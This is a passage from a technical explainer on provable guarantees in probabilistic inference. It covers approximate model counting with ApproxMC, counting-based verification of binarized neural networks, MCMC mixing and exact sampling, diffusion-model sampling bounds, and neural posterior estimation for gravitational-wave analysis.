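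To see why, take two different assignments and a variable x that is true in the first and false in the second. The second assignment satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, because a coin flip decides whether the constraint requires odd or even parity. Including x in the constraint changes the parity of the first assignment but not of the second. So the first also satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, whether or not the second does, and both satisfy it with probability 1/4.

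With m constraints, each solution therefore lands in the chosen cell with probability p = 2^(−m), and any two solutions land there together with probability p². Let N be the number of solutions in the cell and μ = Sp its average. Variances of pairwise independent variables add up, so Var(N) = Sp(1 − p) ≤ μ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays from its average, then gives

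P( |N − μ| ≥ kμ ) ≤ Var(N)/(kμ)² ≤ 1/(k²μ)

For k = ε/(1 + ε), the factor (1 + 1/ε)² in the threshold equals 1/k². If a cell has 9.84 · (1 + 1/ε)² solutions on average (about 50 for ε = 0.8), the probability that its count differs from that average by at least a fraction k of the average is at most 1/9.84, or about 10%, for every ε. Full independence would give a much smaller probability, but it would require a separate random choice for each of the 2ⁿ assignments. A parity constraint on n variables requires only n + 1 random bits.

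The real proof is harder because the program chooses m from the same random cells. Tan and colleagues show that the search can end at a misleading cell in four ways, with probabilities of at most 1/62.5, 1/20.68, 1/10.84 and 1/4.92. These bounds add up to 0.36, so the proof allows a single run to be wrong more than a third of the time.

Taking the median lowers the chance of error. The median of nine runs can be wrong only if at least five of them are, and if each is wrong with probability 0.36, that happens 18.9% of the time. This is why the program makes nine runs for δ = 0.2. An average would be less reliable, since one very high estimate can distort it.

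Smaller values of δ used to require many more runs, 21 for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reduced these numbers to 5 and 19. Yang and Meel noticed that the median is too low only if at least half of the runs are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high, so runs that err in opposite directions do not together make the median wrong. They also round up unusually small cell counts. For ε = 0.8, they raise any count below about 35 to 35, which prevents many underestimates. The probability that a run is too low is then at most 0.157, and the probability that it is too high is at most 0.169. Their version was four times as fast and solved 204 more of 1,890 test formulas.

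*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) traces the worst draws to parities that are the same in all solutions. For example, if every solution has exactly one of A and B true, a parity constraint on just A and B keeps either all the solutions or none. The paper proposes using a SAT solver to certify such parities and drawing constraints that avoid them, which does not weaken the variance bound.

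### From Stockmeyer to today's counters

The idea is much older than the program. In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer used hash functions that Carter and Wegman had devised a few years earlier to show that a randomized algorithm could approximate counts efficiently if it could query an oracle for NP problems. In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random parity constraints to reduce a formula's solutions to one.

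Checking whether any solution satisfies a set of random constraints is enough to give a rough count. A lemma in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) states that if a formula has at least 8 · 2^m solutions, at least one of them satisfies all m random constraints with a probability of at least 1 − 8/49, or about 84%. If the formula has at most 2^m/8 solutions, none of them do, with the same minimum probability. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 64, and ApproxMC narrows that gap by counting the solutions that satisfy the constraints.

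According to Yang and Meel, practical versions became possible in the 2000s, when SAT solvers became good enough. The 2013 version of ApproxMC drew new constraints each time it changed their number. Since 2016, the program has drawn one sequence of constraints and used the first m of them. Each cell therefore contains the next smaller one, which lets the program skip values of m as it searches for the right one. This cut the growth in solver calls from linear to logarithmic in the number of variables. *Approximate Model Counting* (2023) proves that roughly this many calls are necessary, so further speedups have to come from making each call faster.

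Long parity constraints slow the solver down, as *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) points out, and a random constraint includes half of the variables. One remedy is to use sparser constraints, which have a slightly weaker variance bound. Another is to draw constraints only over an independent support, a small set of variables that determines all the others. Tan and colleagues ran ApproxMC on 1,896 formulas from areas such as probabilistic reasoning, circuit design and planning, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. It counted 1,211 of them without independent supports and rounding, and 1,787 with them.

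The annual Model Counting Competition provides little basis for comparing ApproxMC with other approximate counters, because ApproxMC was the only approximate counter among the 16 solvers that Fichte and Hecher list as entrants between 2020 and 2023. Its last entry was as part of a portfolio of solvers. But *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic with Counting* (2026) still uses it as the state-of-the-art approximate counter, alongside the exact counter Ganak.

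Programs that analyze code need formulas about fixed-width integers. Meel's thesis, *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), describes SMTApproxMC, which counts solutions to these formulas by hashing whole machine words instead of single bits. In tests reported in *CSB* (2026), SMTApproxMC counted the solutions to 111 of 661 such formulas, while a newer tool did so for 418 exactly and 640 in its approximate mode.

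### Checking the proof and the program

The guarantee covers the algorithm, but a program that implements it may have bugs. If a SAT solver wrongly reports that a cell has no more solutions, the count comes out too low with no sign of an error. Testing is of limited use because nobody knows the right count for large formulas, and a wrong count on a small one may be due to chance rather than a bug.

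Tan and colleagues proved ApproxMC's guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically. In doing so, they found that one bound in the published proof holds only for ε ≤ 1, a condition the proof had left out. They also changed ApproxMC so that each run produces a certificate, and extracted a program from the Isabelle proof to check the certificates.

For every run of the core procedure, the certificate contains the number of constraints m, enough solutions with m − 1 constraints to reach the threshold, and all the solutions with m constraints. The checker substitutes each listed solution into the formula. To confirm that there are no other solutions with m constraints, it needs a proof of unsatisfiability, which a second verified program checks. Each run needs only one such proof, so the nine runs for δ = 0.2 need nine proofs, however many solver calls the search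 for m required.

The checker also builds the parity constraints itself, from random bits that the user must trust. If the bits are truly random, it accepts an answer outside the promised range with probability at most δ, whatever bugs the counter has. This protects against errors from missed solutions, invented solutions, a wrong m or biased constraints. It does not protect against mistakes in translating the original question into a formula, and the 2024 version did not cover independent supports or rounding.

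The work uncovered an error in how CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC, handled parity constraints. The solver's routine tests with random formulas had missed it. The work also found that ApproxMC sampled its random bits with a slight bias and could enter an infinite loop for some random seeds.

The program still counted solutions for 1,202 formulas when modified to produce certificates, compared with 1,211 before. The checker confirmed only 1,018 of the certificates within the same time and memory limits, and took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average. Most of the failures came from running out of memory.

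### Counting a network's mistakes

In a binarized neural network, each weight and each neuron output has only two possible values. A neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its inputs are 1, after flipping the inputs with negative weights. The few real-valued parameters only affect k. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a neuron's condition simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.065. Since each input is 0 or 1, this means that at least two inputs are 1.

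Clauses can express such conditions using extra variables, so one formula can describe both a network and a property of its inputs and outputs. Several solutions may then share an input and differ only in the extra variables. NPAQ, the tool built by Baluta and colleagues, therefore uses ApproxMC to count distinct settings of the input variables, which is known as projected counting. Dividing this count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability that a uniformly random input has the property.

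They trained 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted income from 66 yes-or-no features of census records. The properties were of three kinds:

- **Robustness:** how many images that differ from a test image in a few pixels get a different label.
- **Trojan attacks:** how many images containing a planted trigger pattern get the label the attacker wants.
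- **Fairness:** how often changing only gender, race or marital status changes the predicted income.

With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ solved 97.1% of the 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. The formulas had up to 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the largest type of network.

The most accurate digit networks (88%) changed their answer on 38.7% of the images with exactly five changed pixels, though 17 of the 30 counts behind this average timed out. For a network with one hidden layer and 76% accuracy, the figure was 22.3%. These figures differ by a factor of 1.7, but the guarantee alone cannot distinguish counts that differ by less than a factor of 3.24. The same limit applies to the reported finding that ordinary networks were more robust than adversarially trained ones in 11 of 16 comparisons, where the averages differed by less than a factor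 of two.

The actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows. On three fairness formulas, lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the counts by about 10% at most, but counting took much longer. The time for the marital status formula rose from 20 minutes to almost nine hours, and with δ = 0.01 as well, the count did not finish in 24 hours.

Simpler methods could have answered many of these questions faster. Only 75 million images differ from a given one in exactly five of 100 pixels, and a computer can run a network this small on all of them. In the trojan tests, the measured shares ranged from 0.15% to 70%. Even for the smallest, sampling about 67,000 random images would take seconds and give an estimate with a standard deviation of a tenth of the true share. Hashing is worth the extra computation for much rarer events, such as one with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, for which sampling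 is infeasible. Baluta and colleagues found that the running time of hashing did not depend noticeably on the size of the count.

The probabilities also assume that all inputs are equally likely. That is reasonable for small changes to a real image, but images made of uniformly random pixels plus a trigger pattern mostly look like noise. Weighted counting could represent a more realistic distribution, but the 2019 work left that for later.

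Counting has since become faster and more trustworthy, but *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still tests it on the 2019 robustness formulas. Its solver handles a neuron's condition directly, without translating it into clauses. Within 5,000 seconds per formula, the new counter solved 868 of 960, compared with 770 for ordinary ApproxMC and 424 for Ganak.

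The difference was larger for certified counts, of which they got 827 and the earlier method got 41. The earlier certificates had to list the values of all the extra variables in every solution, and the new ones have no such variables. Certification again exposed a bug, this time in how the new solver keeps track of neurons whose output is false.

### Why ordinary networks do not fit

Most networks compute with floating-point numbers, which make the formulas much larger. A binarized neuron only counts bits, but an ordinary neuron with 100 inputs performs 100 multiplications and about as many additions, and each operation takes a circuit of hundreds or thousands of logic gates to align, add, normalize and round the numbers. The formula also has to fix the order of the additions, because rounding makes the result depend on that order. According to Yang and colleagues, even binarized networks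 with a few hundred neurons can produce formulas with millions of clauses.

A count over floating-point inputs would also be harder to interpret, because the format is densest near zero. Almost half of all 32-bit patterns represent numbers between −1 and 1, so choosing a pattern uniformly at random is very different from choosing a number uniformly from a range. The count would have to weight the patterns to correct for this. If the inputs are real numbers instead, a property usually has infinitely many solutions or none, so one would estimate a volume, which branch-and-bound verifiers can bound from above and below. Yang and colleagues suggest quantized networks, which store their weights as small integers, as a next step for certified counting.

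## Markov chain and diffusion samplers: proving how long to run

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't require a logical formula and a SAT solver, as ApproxMC does. It needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two combinations, and it handles real numbers as easily as yes-or-no variables. This makes it the standard tool for posteriors that exact methods can't compute, but it is hard to know when to stop running it.

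### From ratios to a posterior

The Metropolis method, the classic form of MCMC, proposes a random change to the current combination. If the new combination is more probable, the method accepts it. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it is the new combination's probability divided by the old one's.

Take the patient with a positive test. The joint probabilities are 0.009 for having the condition and 0.0495 for being healthy. The chain has two states, and each step proposes the other one. From "condition" it always moves to "healthy," and from "healthy" it moves to "condition" with probability 0.009/0.0495 = 2/11. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance:

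P(condition) · 1 = P(healthy) · 2/11

This gives P(condition) = 2/13 ≈ 0.154, the correct posterior. The evidence probability, 0.0585, cancels from the ratio, so the method never computes it. If the chain starts in "healthy," its probability of being in "condition" is 0.182 after one step, 0.149 after two, 0.155 after three and 0.154 after four.

If a Markov chain can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, its distribution converges to a single stationary distribution wherever it starts. This is the asymptotic guarantee mentioned earlier. It gives no rate of convergence, so it applies equally to a chain that gets close in four steps and one that needs four trillion.

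The mixing time measures how quickly a chain converges. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) defines it as the smallest t for which the distributions after t steps from any two starting states are within a total variation distance of 1/4. Running the chain for another mixing time divides the distance by at least four, so four mixing times bring it below 0.01. For the medical chain, the distance after t steps is (2/11)^t, so the mixing time is one step. A proven upper bound on the mixing time gives a guarantee for a finite run.

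### A slow chain that looks settled

Suppose that a chain has two equally likely states and switches between them with probability q per step. Let p be the probability that it is in its starting state. One step changes p to p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which multiplies the difference p − ½ by 1 − 2q. The difference starts at ½, so the total variation distance from the stationary distribution after t steps is

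½(1 − 2q)^t

If q is one in a million, the distance falls to 0.01 after ln(50)/(2q) steps, or about 1.96 million. After 10,000 steps it is still 0.49, and 99% of runs have never switched states, so the estimate from each of those runs gives its starting state probability 1.

Two million steps yield only one nearly correct sample. Estimating a state's probability from the share of time a single run spends there requires many switches. The standard deviation of that share is about 1/√(4qt), so reducing it to 0.01 takes 2.5 billion steps, compared with 2,500 independent draws.

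Chains like this arise when a posterior has two separate peaks and the method changes one variable at a time. The chain moves freely within a peak, and a plot of its path shows no problem. But to reach the other peak, it must pass through a series of improbable states.

### Proving that a chain mixes fast

The ferromagnetic Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, shows both the problem and a remedy. Each vertex of a graph is plus or minus, and the weight of a combination of signs is β to the power of the number of edges whose two ends agree, with β above 1. In a graph of 20 vertices, all linked to one another, the ends of all 190 edges agree when every vertex is plus, but those of only 90 agree when half are plus. With β = 1.5, the 184,756 half-plus combinations together have less than a trillionth of the weight of the all-plus combination. A chain that updates one vertex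 at a time has to pass through them to get from mostly plus to mostly minus, and in the long run it visits them about once in four trillion steps.

The Swendsen–Wang method avoids this bottleneck by changing many vertices together. In each round it keeps each agreeing edge with probability 1 − 1/β. The kept edges divide the vertices into connected clusters, and a separate fair coin flip sets all the vertices in each cluster to plus or minus. With β = 1.5, the method keeps a third of the agreeing edges on average. Starting from the all-plus state, the 20 vertices form a single cluster about 99% of the time, and in half of those cases the coin flip turns them all to minus in one round.

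Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for sampling from this model in 1993, using a different chain. *Random cluster dynamics for the Ising model is rapidly mixing* (Guo and Jerrum, 2016) proved a polynomial bound on the Swendsen–Wang method's mixing time for every graph and every β. Later bounds are much tighter. *Rapid Mixing of Glauber Dynamics for Monotone Systems via Entropic Independence* (2025) proves that a related chain, which updates one edge at a time, mixes in near-linear time on any graph if external fields favor the same spin at every vertex. *An Õ(n²)-Time Sampler for Zero-Field Ferromagnetic Ising Models* (2026) gives a sampler for the case without a field that runs in roughly n² time for n vertices.

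A bound that grows slowly with n can still be too large to use. *Edge-Tilting Field Dynamics* (2026) proves that with an external field, the Swendsen–Wang method needs only on the order of log n rounds if no vertex has more than a fixed number of neighbors. The factor in front of log n is (βΔ)^(4/δ²), where Δ is the largest number of neighbors and δ measures the field's strength. For β = 1.5, Δ = 4 and δ = 0.5, this factor is 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion. The method is probably much faster, but the proof does not show it. Without a field, the log n bound can fail. *Near-linear-Time Sampling of the Ferromagnetic Ising Model at the Tree Uniqueness Threshold* (2026) constructs graphs with three neighbors per vertex and no field on which the method needs at least on the order of n^(1/8) rounds.

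### Langevin sampling of single peaks

For real-valued variables, the best-understood case is a log-concave distribution, whose log density curves downward everywhere, so it has only one peak. The posterior of a logistic regression with a Gaussian prior is an example. Langevin Monte Carlo takes a small step uphill and adds noise:

new x = x + h · (gradient of the log density at x) + √(2h) · (standard Gaussian noise)

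The normalizing constant disappears from the gradient, just as it cancels from the Metropolis ratio. However, the finite step size h introduces an error that remains however long the chain runs. For a Gaussian with variance 1, the chain settles at a variance of 1/(1 − h/2), which is 1.053 for h = 0.1. A smaller h reduces the error but also shortens each step.

Under the best-known guarantees, plain Langevin takes on the order of d/ε² steps in d dimensions to get within total variation distance ε of the target distribution. A variant with momentum takes about √d/ε steps. *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) calls methods whose cost grows as a power of 1/ε "low-accuracy," and those whose cost grows only with powers of log(1/ε) "high-accuracy." High-accuracy methods usually remove the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each move, which requires computing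 ratios of densities.

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions*, showed how to accept and reject with gradients alone. The correct acceptance probability is proportional to e^w, where w is a difference in log density. This difference is the total of the gradient along a path, so the gradient at a random point of the path gives an estimate W of w that is right on average. Suppose that every W lies between −1 and 1. The algorithm draws a random number J from a Poisson distribution with mean 2, collects J independent estimates, and accepts with probability

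(1 + W₁)/2 · (1 + W₂)/2 · … · (1 + W_J)/2

The average of this product over all the random choices is exactly e^(w−1), so the algorithm accepts at the right rate without computing w. For smooth log densities that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality (a condition somewhat weaker than strong log-concavity), the number of gradient evaluations grows about as κ√d times powers of log(1/ε). The condition number κ is large when the distribution is much wider in some directions than in others. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many gradient evaluations with plain Langevin, and about twice as many with this method.

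The best possible rate is still unknown, as *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) points out. Until *Shifted Composition IV* (2025), every known bound grew at least in proportion to κ. A more serious limitation is the assumption itself, which *Accelerating Langevin Monte Carlo via Efficient Stochastic Runge–Kutta Methods beyond Log-Concavity* (2026) describes as "hardly satisfied in practice." It rules out posteriors with two separate peaks, which are the ones where local moves get stuck.

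### Coupling from the past

Even after a chain has run for its proved mixing time, a sample's distribution is only close to the stationary distribution (*Markov Chains and Algorithmic Applications*, EPFL lecture notes). *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics* (Propp and Wilson, 1996) introduced a method that samples from the stationary distribution exactly and determines its own running time. The method uses the same random numbers for every possible starting state, and starts the chain further and further in the past until the starting state no longer affects the result.

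1. Draw the random numbers for the last step before time 0. They determine where each state would move.
2. Follow every state to time 0. If all of them end up in the same state, output that state.
3. Otherwise, start earlier, usually twice as far back. Draw new random numbers for the added steps, keep the old ones for the later steps, and return to step 2.

In the medical chain, the random numbers for one step either send both states to "healthy," with probability 9/11, or swap the two states, with probability 2/11. The algorithm goes back until it finds a step that sends both states to "healthy," then applies the swaps that came after it. An even number of swaps gives "healthy" and an odd number gives "condition." The probability of an even number is (9/11)/(1 − (2/11)²) = 11/13, so the algorithm returns "condition" with probability exactly 2/13.

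The result is exact because a chain that had been running forever would be in its stationary distribution at time 0. Whatever state that chain was in when the algorithm's steps began, those steps would lead it to the same output.

Running forward until all the states meet does not work. In this example they can meet only at "healthy," so the output would always be "healthy." Discarding long runs causes a similar error. If we discard every run that needs more than one step, the rest all return "healthy," since "condition" requires at least one swap.

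Following every state is impossible when there are 2ⁿ of them, but some models have an order that makes it unnecessary. In the ferromagnetic Ising model, adding pluses to a combination never makes a vertex less likely to become plus. If two chains use suitable shared random numbers and one starts with a plus everywhere the other has one, this remains true at every step. Every chain therefore stays between the one started from all pluses and the one started from all minuses, so when those two meet, all the chains have met. Novotny's *Introduction to the Propp-Wilson Method of Exact Sampling for the Ising Model* applies this to models with uniform and random fields.

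Exact samples are independent draws from the posterior, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it does to forward sampling. If the chain is slow, the method takes a long time, but its samples are still exact. For the two-state chain with q equal to one in a million, the two starting states take at least half a million steps on average to meet.

### What diagnostics can miss

Most users of MCMC have neither a useful bound on the mixing time nor a model with a convenient order. They rely on convergence diagnostics, statistical checks on the chain's output. The best-known one is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It runs several chains from different starting points and compares the variation between them with the variation inside them. For long runs it is approximately

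R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance inside a chain. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. Common cutoffs are 1.1 and, more strictly, 1.01.

Suppose that a posterior has equally likely peaks at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and that no chain crosses between them during the run. If two of four chains start near each peak, B is 33.3 and R-hat is about 5.9, a clear warning. If all four start near the same peak, R-hat is close to 1. When each chain is equally likely to start near either peak, the chance that all of them start near the same one is 1 in 8 with four chains and 1 in 512 with ten.

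Running more chains helps much less when one peak is hard to find. If only 1% of starting points lead to a tall, narrow peak, four chains will all miss it 96% of the time, even if it contains half the probability. R-hat compares the chains with one another, so it cannot detect a region that none of them has visited. Sound bounds computed separately can reveal such failures, as they did with the Pyro sampler's error described earlier.

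Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that the difficulty extends to every possible diagnostic, including those that inspect the program that generates the chain's moves. In their version of the task, the diagnostic receives that program, the starting state and a correct upper bound on the mixing time. It only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its stationary distribution after t steps from one that is still far from it after ct steps, and any answer is acceptable for chains in between. This is still as hard as deciding whether two programs that output random strings have similar or very different output distributions, and complexity theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can do that.

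The margin c can be large. If the known bound on the mixing time is a million steps and t is 1,000, the condition allows a c of about 89 when "close" means within 0.15 and "far" means beyond 0.35. Checking convergence from every starting state is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. These are worst-case results, like the hardness theorems for Bayesian networks, so reliable checks may still exist for particular kinds of chains. But passing a general-purpose diagnostic doesn't prove that a chain has converged.

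### Diffusion models and the learned score

Diffusion models, mentioned earlier as competitors to probabilistic circuits, are also samplers, and they have a way around separate peaks. In training, a network sees data with Gaussian noise added and learns to predict the noise. Its predictions give an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. If x is a noisy point and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

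score(x) = (average clean point given x − x) / σ²

To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and follows the estimated scores through decreasing noise levels. Enough noise blurs the distribution's separate peaks into one, so a sample can move toward any of them early on without having to cross a gap later.

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved that accurate scores are enough. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

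- The score changes at a limited rate: moving a distance r changes it by at most Lr, at every noise level.
- The average squared length of a data point is finite.
- The data distribution has a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian.
- The mean squared error of the estimated score is at most ε_score² at each noise level used.

Up to a constant factor, the total variation distance between the samples and the data distribution is then at most

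√KL · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)√T + ε_score√T

Here KL is the divergence from the third assumption, T is how long the noising process runs, h is the step size, and m is the square root of the average squared length of a data point. The first term comes from starting with pure noise, the second from taking finite steps, and the third from errors in the learned score. If the score error is small enough, getting within ε takes about L²d/ε² steps. That matches the best rate for Langevin sampling, but the theorem allows the target distribution to have any number of peaks.

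The theorem reduces sampling to learning the score, but guaranteeing that the score is learned accurately remains an open problem. Chen and colleagues say that such a guarantee would require an understanding of neural network training that is currently out of reach. For some distributions, including certain mixtures of Gaussians, known hardness results imply that no efficient algorithm can learn the score. The score error also cannot be determined from the training loss alone, because the two differ by a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution. So in practice nobody can measure ε_score and use it to compute a numerical bound.

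The bound also concerns how well the model reproduces its data. Estimating how often a finished image generator produces a certain kind of picture doesn't require it, because the outputs are independent draws from the generator's own distribution. Counting the pictures of that kind in a sample gives an estimate with a Hoeffding guarantee, however inaccurate the scores are.

### Fewer steps and smaller errors

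Later work improved the step count. The 2022 bound grows as 1/ε², which means about 300,000 steps, before constants and logarithms, for a 32 × 32 color image with 3,072 dimensions, L = 1 and ε = 0.1. The gradient-only rejection method of Chen and colleagues also works for diffusion models, where the number of steps grows only with powers of log(1/ε). The relevant dimension is also smaller, because it is the data's intrinsic dimension. This is roughly k for data on a k-dimensional surface and at most log N for a distribution over N points, or about 14 for a million points, whatever the number of pixels. Their guarantee for the data distribution itself uses a weaker distance than total variation, one that ignores differences too fine to detect with a smooth function.

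Such speedups have limits. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (Xun and Price, 2026) proves that in the worst case any sampler needs about √d score evaluations, even to achieve a total variation distance just below 0.99. The hard distributions in the proof have peaks at a random selection of the corners of a d-dimensional cube. If the noise is too high for the number of peaks, the score averages over so many of them that it contains no information about which corners were selected. If the noise is too low, most queries land far from any peak, where the estimated score can be wrong with almost no effect on the average error. Only a narrow range of noise levels is informative, and because the number of peaks is unknown, the sampler has to search about √d levels to find it. The best upper bound under the paper's assumptions is about d.

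Running evaluations in parallel does not remove the limit. Kou and Wang (2026) showed in *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* that some distributions need about d^(1/3) successive rounds, and others on the order of d, even when each round can use polynomially many evaluations. Practical samplers often produce good images in a few steps, so image distributions are presumably easier to sample than these constructions.

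The score term, ε_score√T, grows with the length of the process. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, found that this growth is often avoidable, though most previous analyses had accepted it as unavoidable. The earlier proofs compare the entire paths of the ideal and actual processes, although only the endpoints matter and later steps can correct early errors. For distributions without well-separated peaks, the new bound replaces √T with the square root of a logarithm that does not depend on T, plus a term that is small when the score is accurate.

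With separate peaks, the improvement applies only to some quantities. A property whose average is the same in every peak is estimated accurately, but the relative weights of the peaks may be wrong. For example, if cat and dog pictures are equally bright on average, a model of both could get the average brightness right and the share of dogs wrong. This fits experiments in which diffusion models produced convincing images but in the wrong proportions. It is also a milder form of the two-state chain's problem, where a short run describes one state perfectly but gives no information about the other's probability.

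### Conditioning a diffusion model on evidence

Sampling from a diffusion model, like forward sampling from a Bayesian network, becomes difficult when the samples must be conditioned on evidence. For example, a hospital scanner records a limited number of noisy measurements y = Ax + noise of an image x, and the aim is to sample from the posterior over images given y, using a diffusion model as the prior. Before the diffusion process adds noise to the image, the posterior's score is easy to compute, because Bayes' rule just adds a term for the measurements to the prior's score. But diffusion sampling needs the posterior's score at every noise level, and the prior's scores do not provide it.

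Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, proved that no algorithm can sample from the posterior efficiently in general if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. Let f be a one-way function, and suppose each data point is a random bit string s followed by f(s). Such data are easy to generate because f is easy to compute. But if we observe only f(s), a sample from the posterior contains a bit string that f maps to the observed value, so an efficient posterior sampler would invert f.

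The proof must also show that a network of reasonable size can compute the scores, because otherwise the difficulty might lie in the prior. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in a number restricted to a fine grid, with the bit determining whether the grid is shifted by half a spacing. The score is simple at high noise levels because the noise smooths out the grid, while at low noise levels the grid points stay separate and rounding to the nearest one gives the score.

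The only general method left is essentially rejection sampling, which takes time exponential in the number of measurements m. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, every method needs exponential time. This result applies to typical measurements of the constructed distribution, whereas the Dagum–Luby theorem shows only that inference is hard for some evidence. It also implies that a polynomial number of parallel samples is not enough, in general, for sequential Monte Carlo, the correction that Dang and colleagues applied to language models.

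The hard distribution is artificial, and Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) note in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* that an estimate of x to within a distance of 1/3 identifies s immediately. They concluded that the hardness may lie entirely in finding the right region. Their algorithm draws an unconditional sample from the diffusion model, then runs Langevin steps on a version of the problem with extra measurement noise, which it gradually reduces to the true level. This takes polynomial time for a strongly log-concave prior with a smooth score. It also takes polynomial time if the prior is nearly log-concave only near typical points, provided that a sufficiently accurate rough estimate of x is available. The theorem requires a bound on the average fourth power of the score error, which is stricter than the mean-square bound that suffices without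 evidence.

*Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) gives a guarantee that can hold for posteriors with several peaks. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the posterior's shape, and it is unclear which priors and measurements satisfy that assumption.

Lee, Xu and Chi (2026), in *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, avoided both log-concavity and the rough estimate by choosing a specific problem, in which most of a signal's coordinates are zero and the rest follow a Gaussian distribution. For several standard kinds of measurement matrix, a similar Langevin method samples from the posterior in polynomial time, with a total variation error on the order of ε plus a term for the score error. It needs close to the minimum number of measurements.

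The proven bound on the number of steps grows as n⁶/(mk²σ²ε⁶), where n is the number of coordinates, m is the number of measurements, k is the expected number of nonzero coordinates, and σ is the noise level. With n = 1,000, m = 200, k = 20, and σ = ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10²¹ steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

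## Gravitational-wave analysis: correcting a neural network's posterior

A neural network can also output a posterior directly, without conditioning a general model of the data on each new observation. This is called amortized inference, and it has no accuracy guarantee by itself. Gravitational-wave astronomers use it in published work because they can correct the network's output with the probabilities of the physical model. *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021) introduced the main system, DINGO (Deep Inference for Gravitational-wave Observations).

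### From a signal to its source

When two black holes spiral into each other and merge, they send out gravitational waves, which the LIGO and Virgo detectors record as a faint signal in noise. Fifteen numbers describe the source: two masses, six numbers for the spins, the distance, two sky coordinates, two angles for the orientation, and the time and phase of the merger. Describing a pair of neutron stars takes two more numbers, which measure how easily each star deforms.

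For any choice of these numbers, the probability of the data is easy to compute. A program simulates the wave and subtracts it from the data. The remainder should be noise, which astronomers assume to be Gaussian with a known strength σ_k at each frequency k. If r_k is the remainder at frequency k, then up to a constant

log p(data | parameters) = −½ · Σ |r_k|² / σ_k²

This is the likelihood, and multiplying it by the prior gives the joint probability. The evidence probability is harder to compute because it is an integral over all 15 parameters.

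Astronomers usually get around this with Markov chain Monte Carlo or with nested sampling, which keeps a set of points and repeatedly replaces the least likely one with a likelier one. These methods take days to weeks per event, according to *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026), which therefore used DINGO for most of its events. Speed also matters because merging neutron stars can give off light. In 2017, astronomers found the light from one merger, GW170817, 11 hours after the merger, helped by a sky position computed from its gravitational waves.

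### Training on simulated signals

DINGO uses neural posterior estimation. A program draws parameters θ from the prior, simulates the resulting signal and adds noise to produce data d. The network takes d and outputs a distribution q(θ|d), and training minimizes the average of −log q(θ|d) at the parameters that produced the data. The exact posterior minimizes this average over all possible distributions, but a network with limited size and training only approximates it.

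The network represents its output distribution with a normalizing flow, an invertible function that turns simple random numbers into parameters. For example, if u is a standard Gaussian number and θ = 3 + 2u, then the density at θ is half the density at u, because the function stretches intervals by a factor of two. A flow chains together many invertible functions that are more flexible than this one and whose settings depend on the data. The network can therefore draw samples and compute their exact density, which the correction requires.

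The 2021 version analyzed eight events 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than standard algorithms. Neutron-star mergers were harder to analyze because their signals last for minutes and can take tens of millions of numbers to represent. *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2025) used a rough estimate of the masses to compress the data about a hundredfold. Its network infers all 17 parameters in one second. The fastest earlier methods of comparable accuracy took six minutes to infer the sky position and two hours to infer all the parameters.

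### Weighting the draws

Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, added the correction. It is importance sampling, with the network as the proposal, the distribution that supplies the draws:

1. Draw n sets of parameters from the network.
2. Give each draw the weight w = p(d|θ)p(θ) / q(θ|d), its joint probability under the physical model divided by its probability under the network.
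3. Average the weights to estimate the evidence probability.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is that draw's share of the corrected posterior.
5. Compute the effective sample size, n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw². It equals n if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates.

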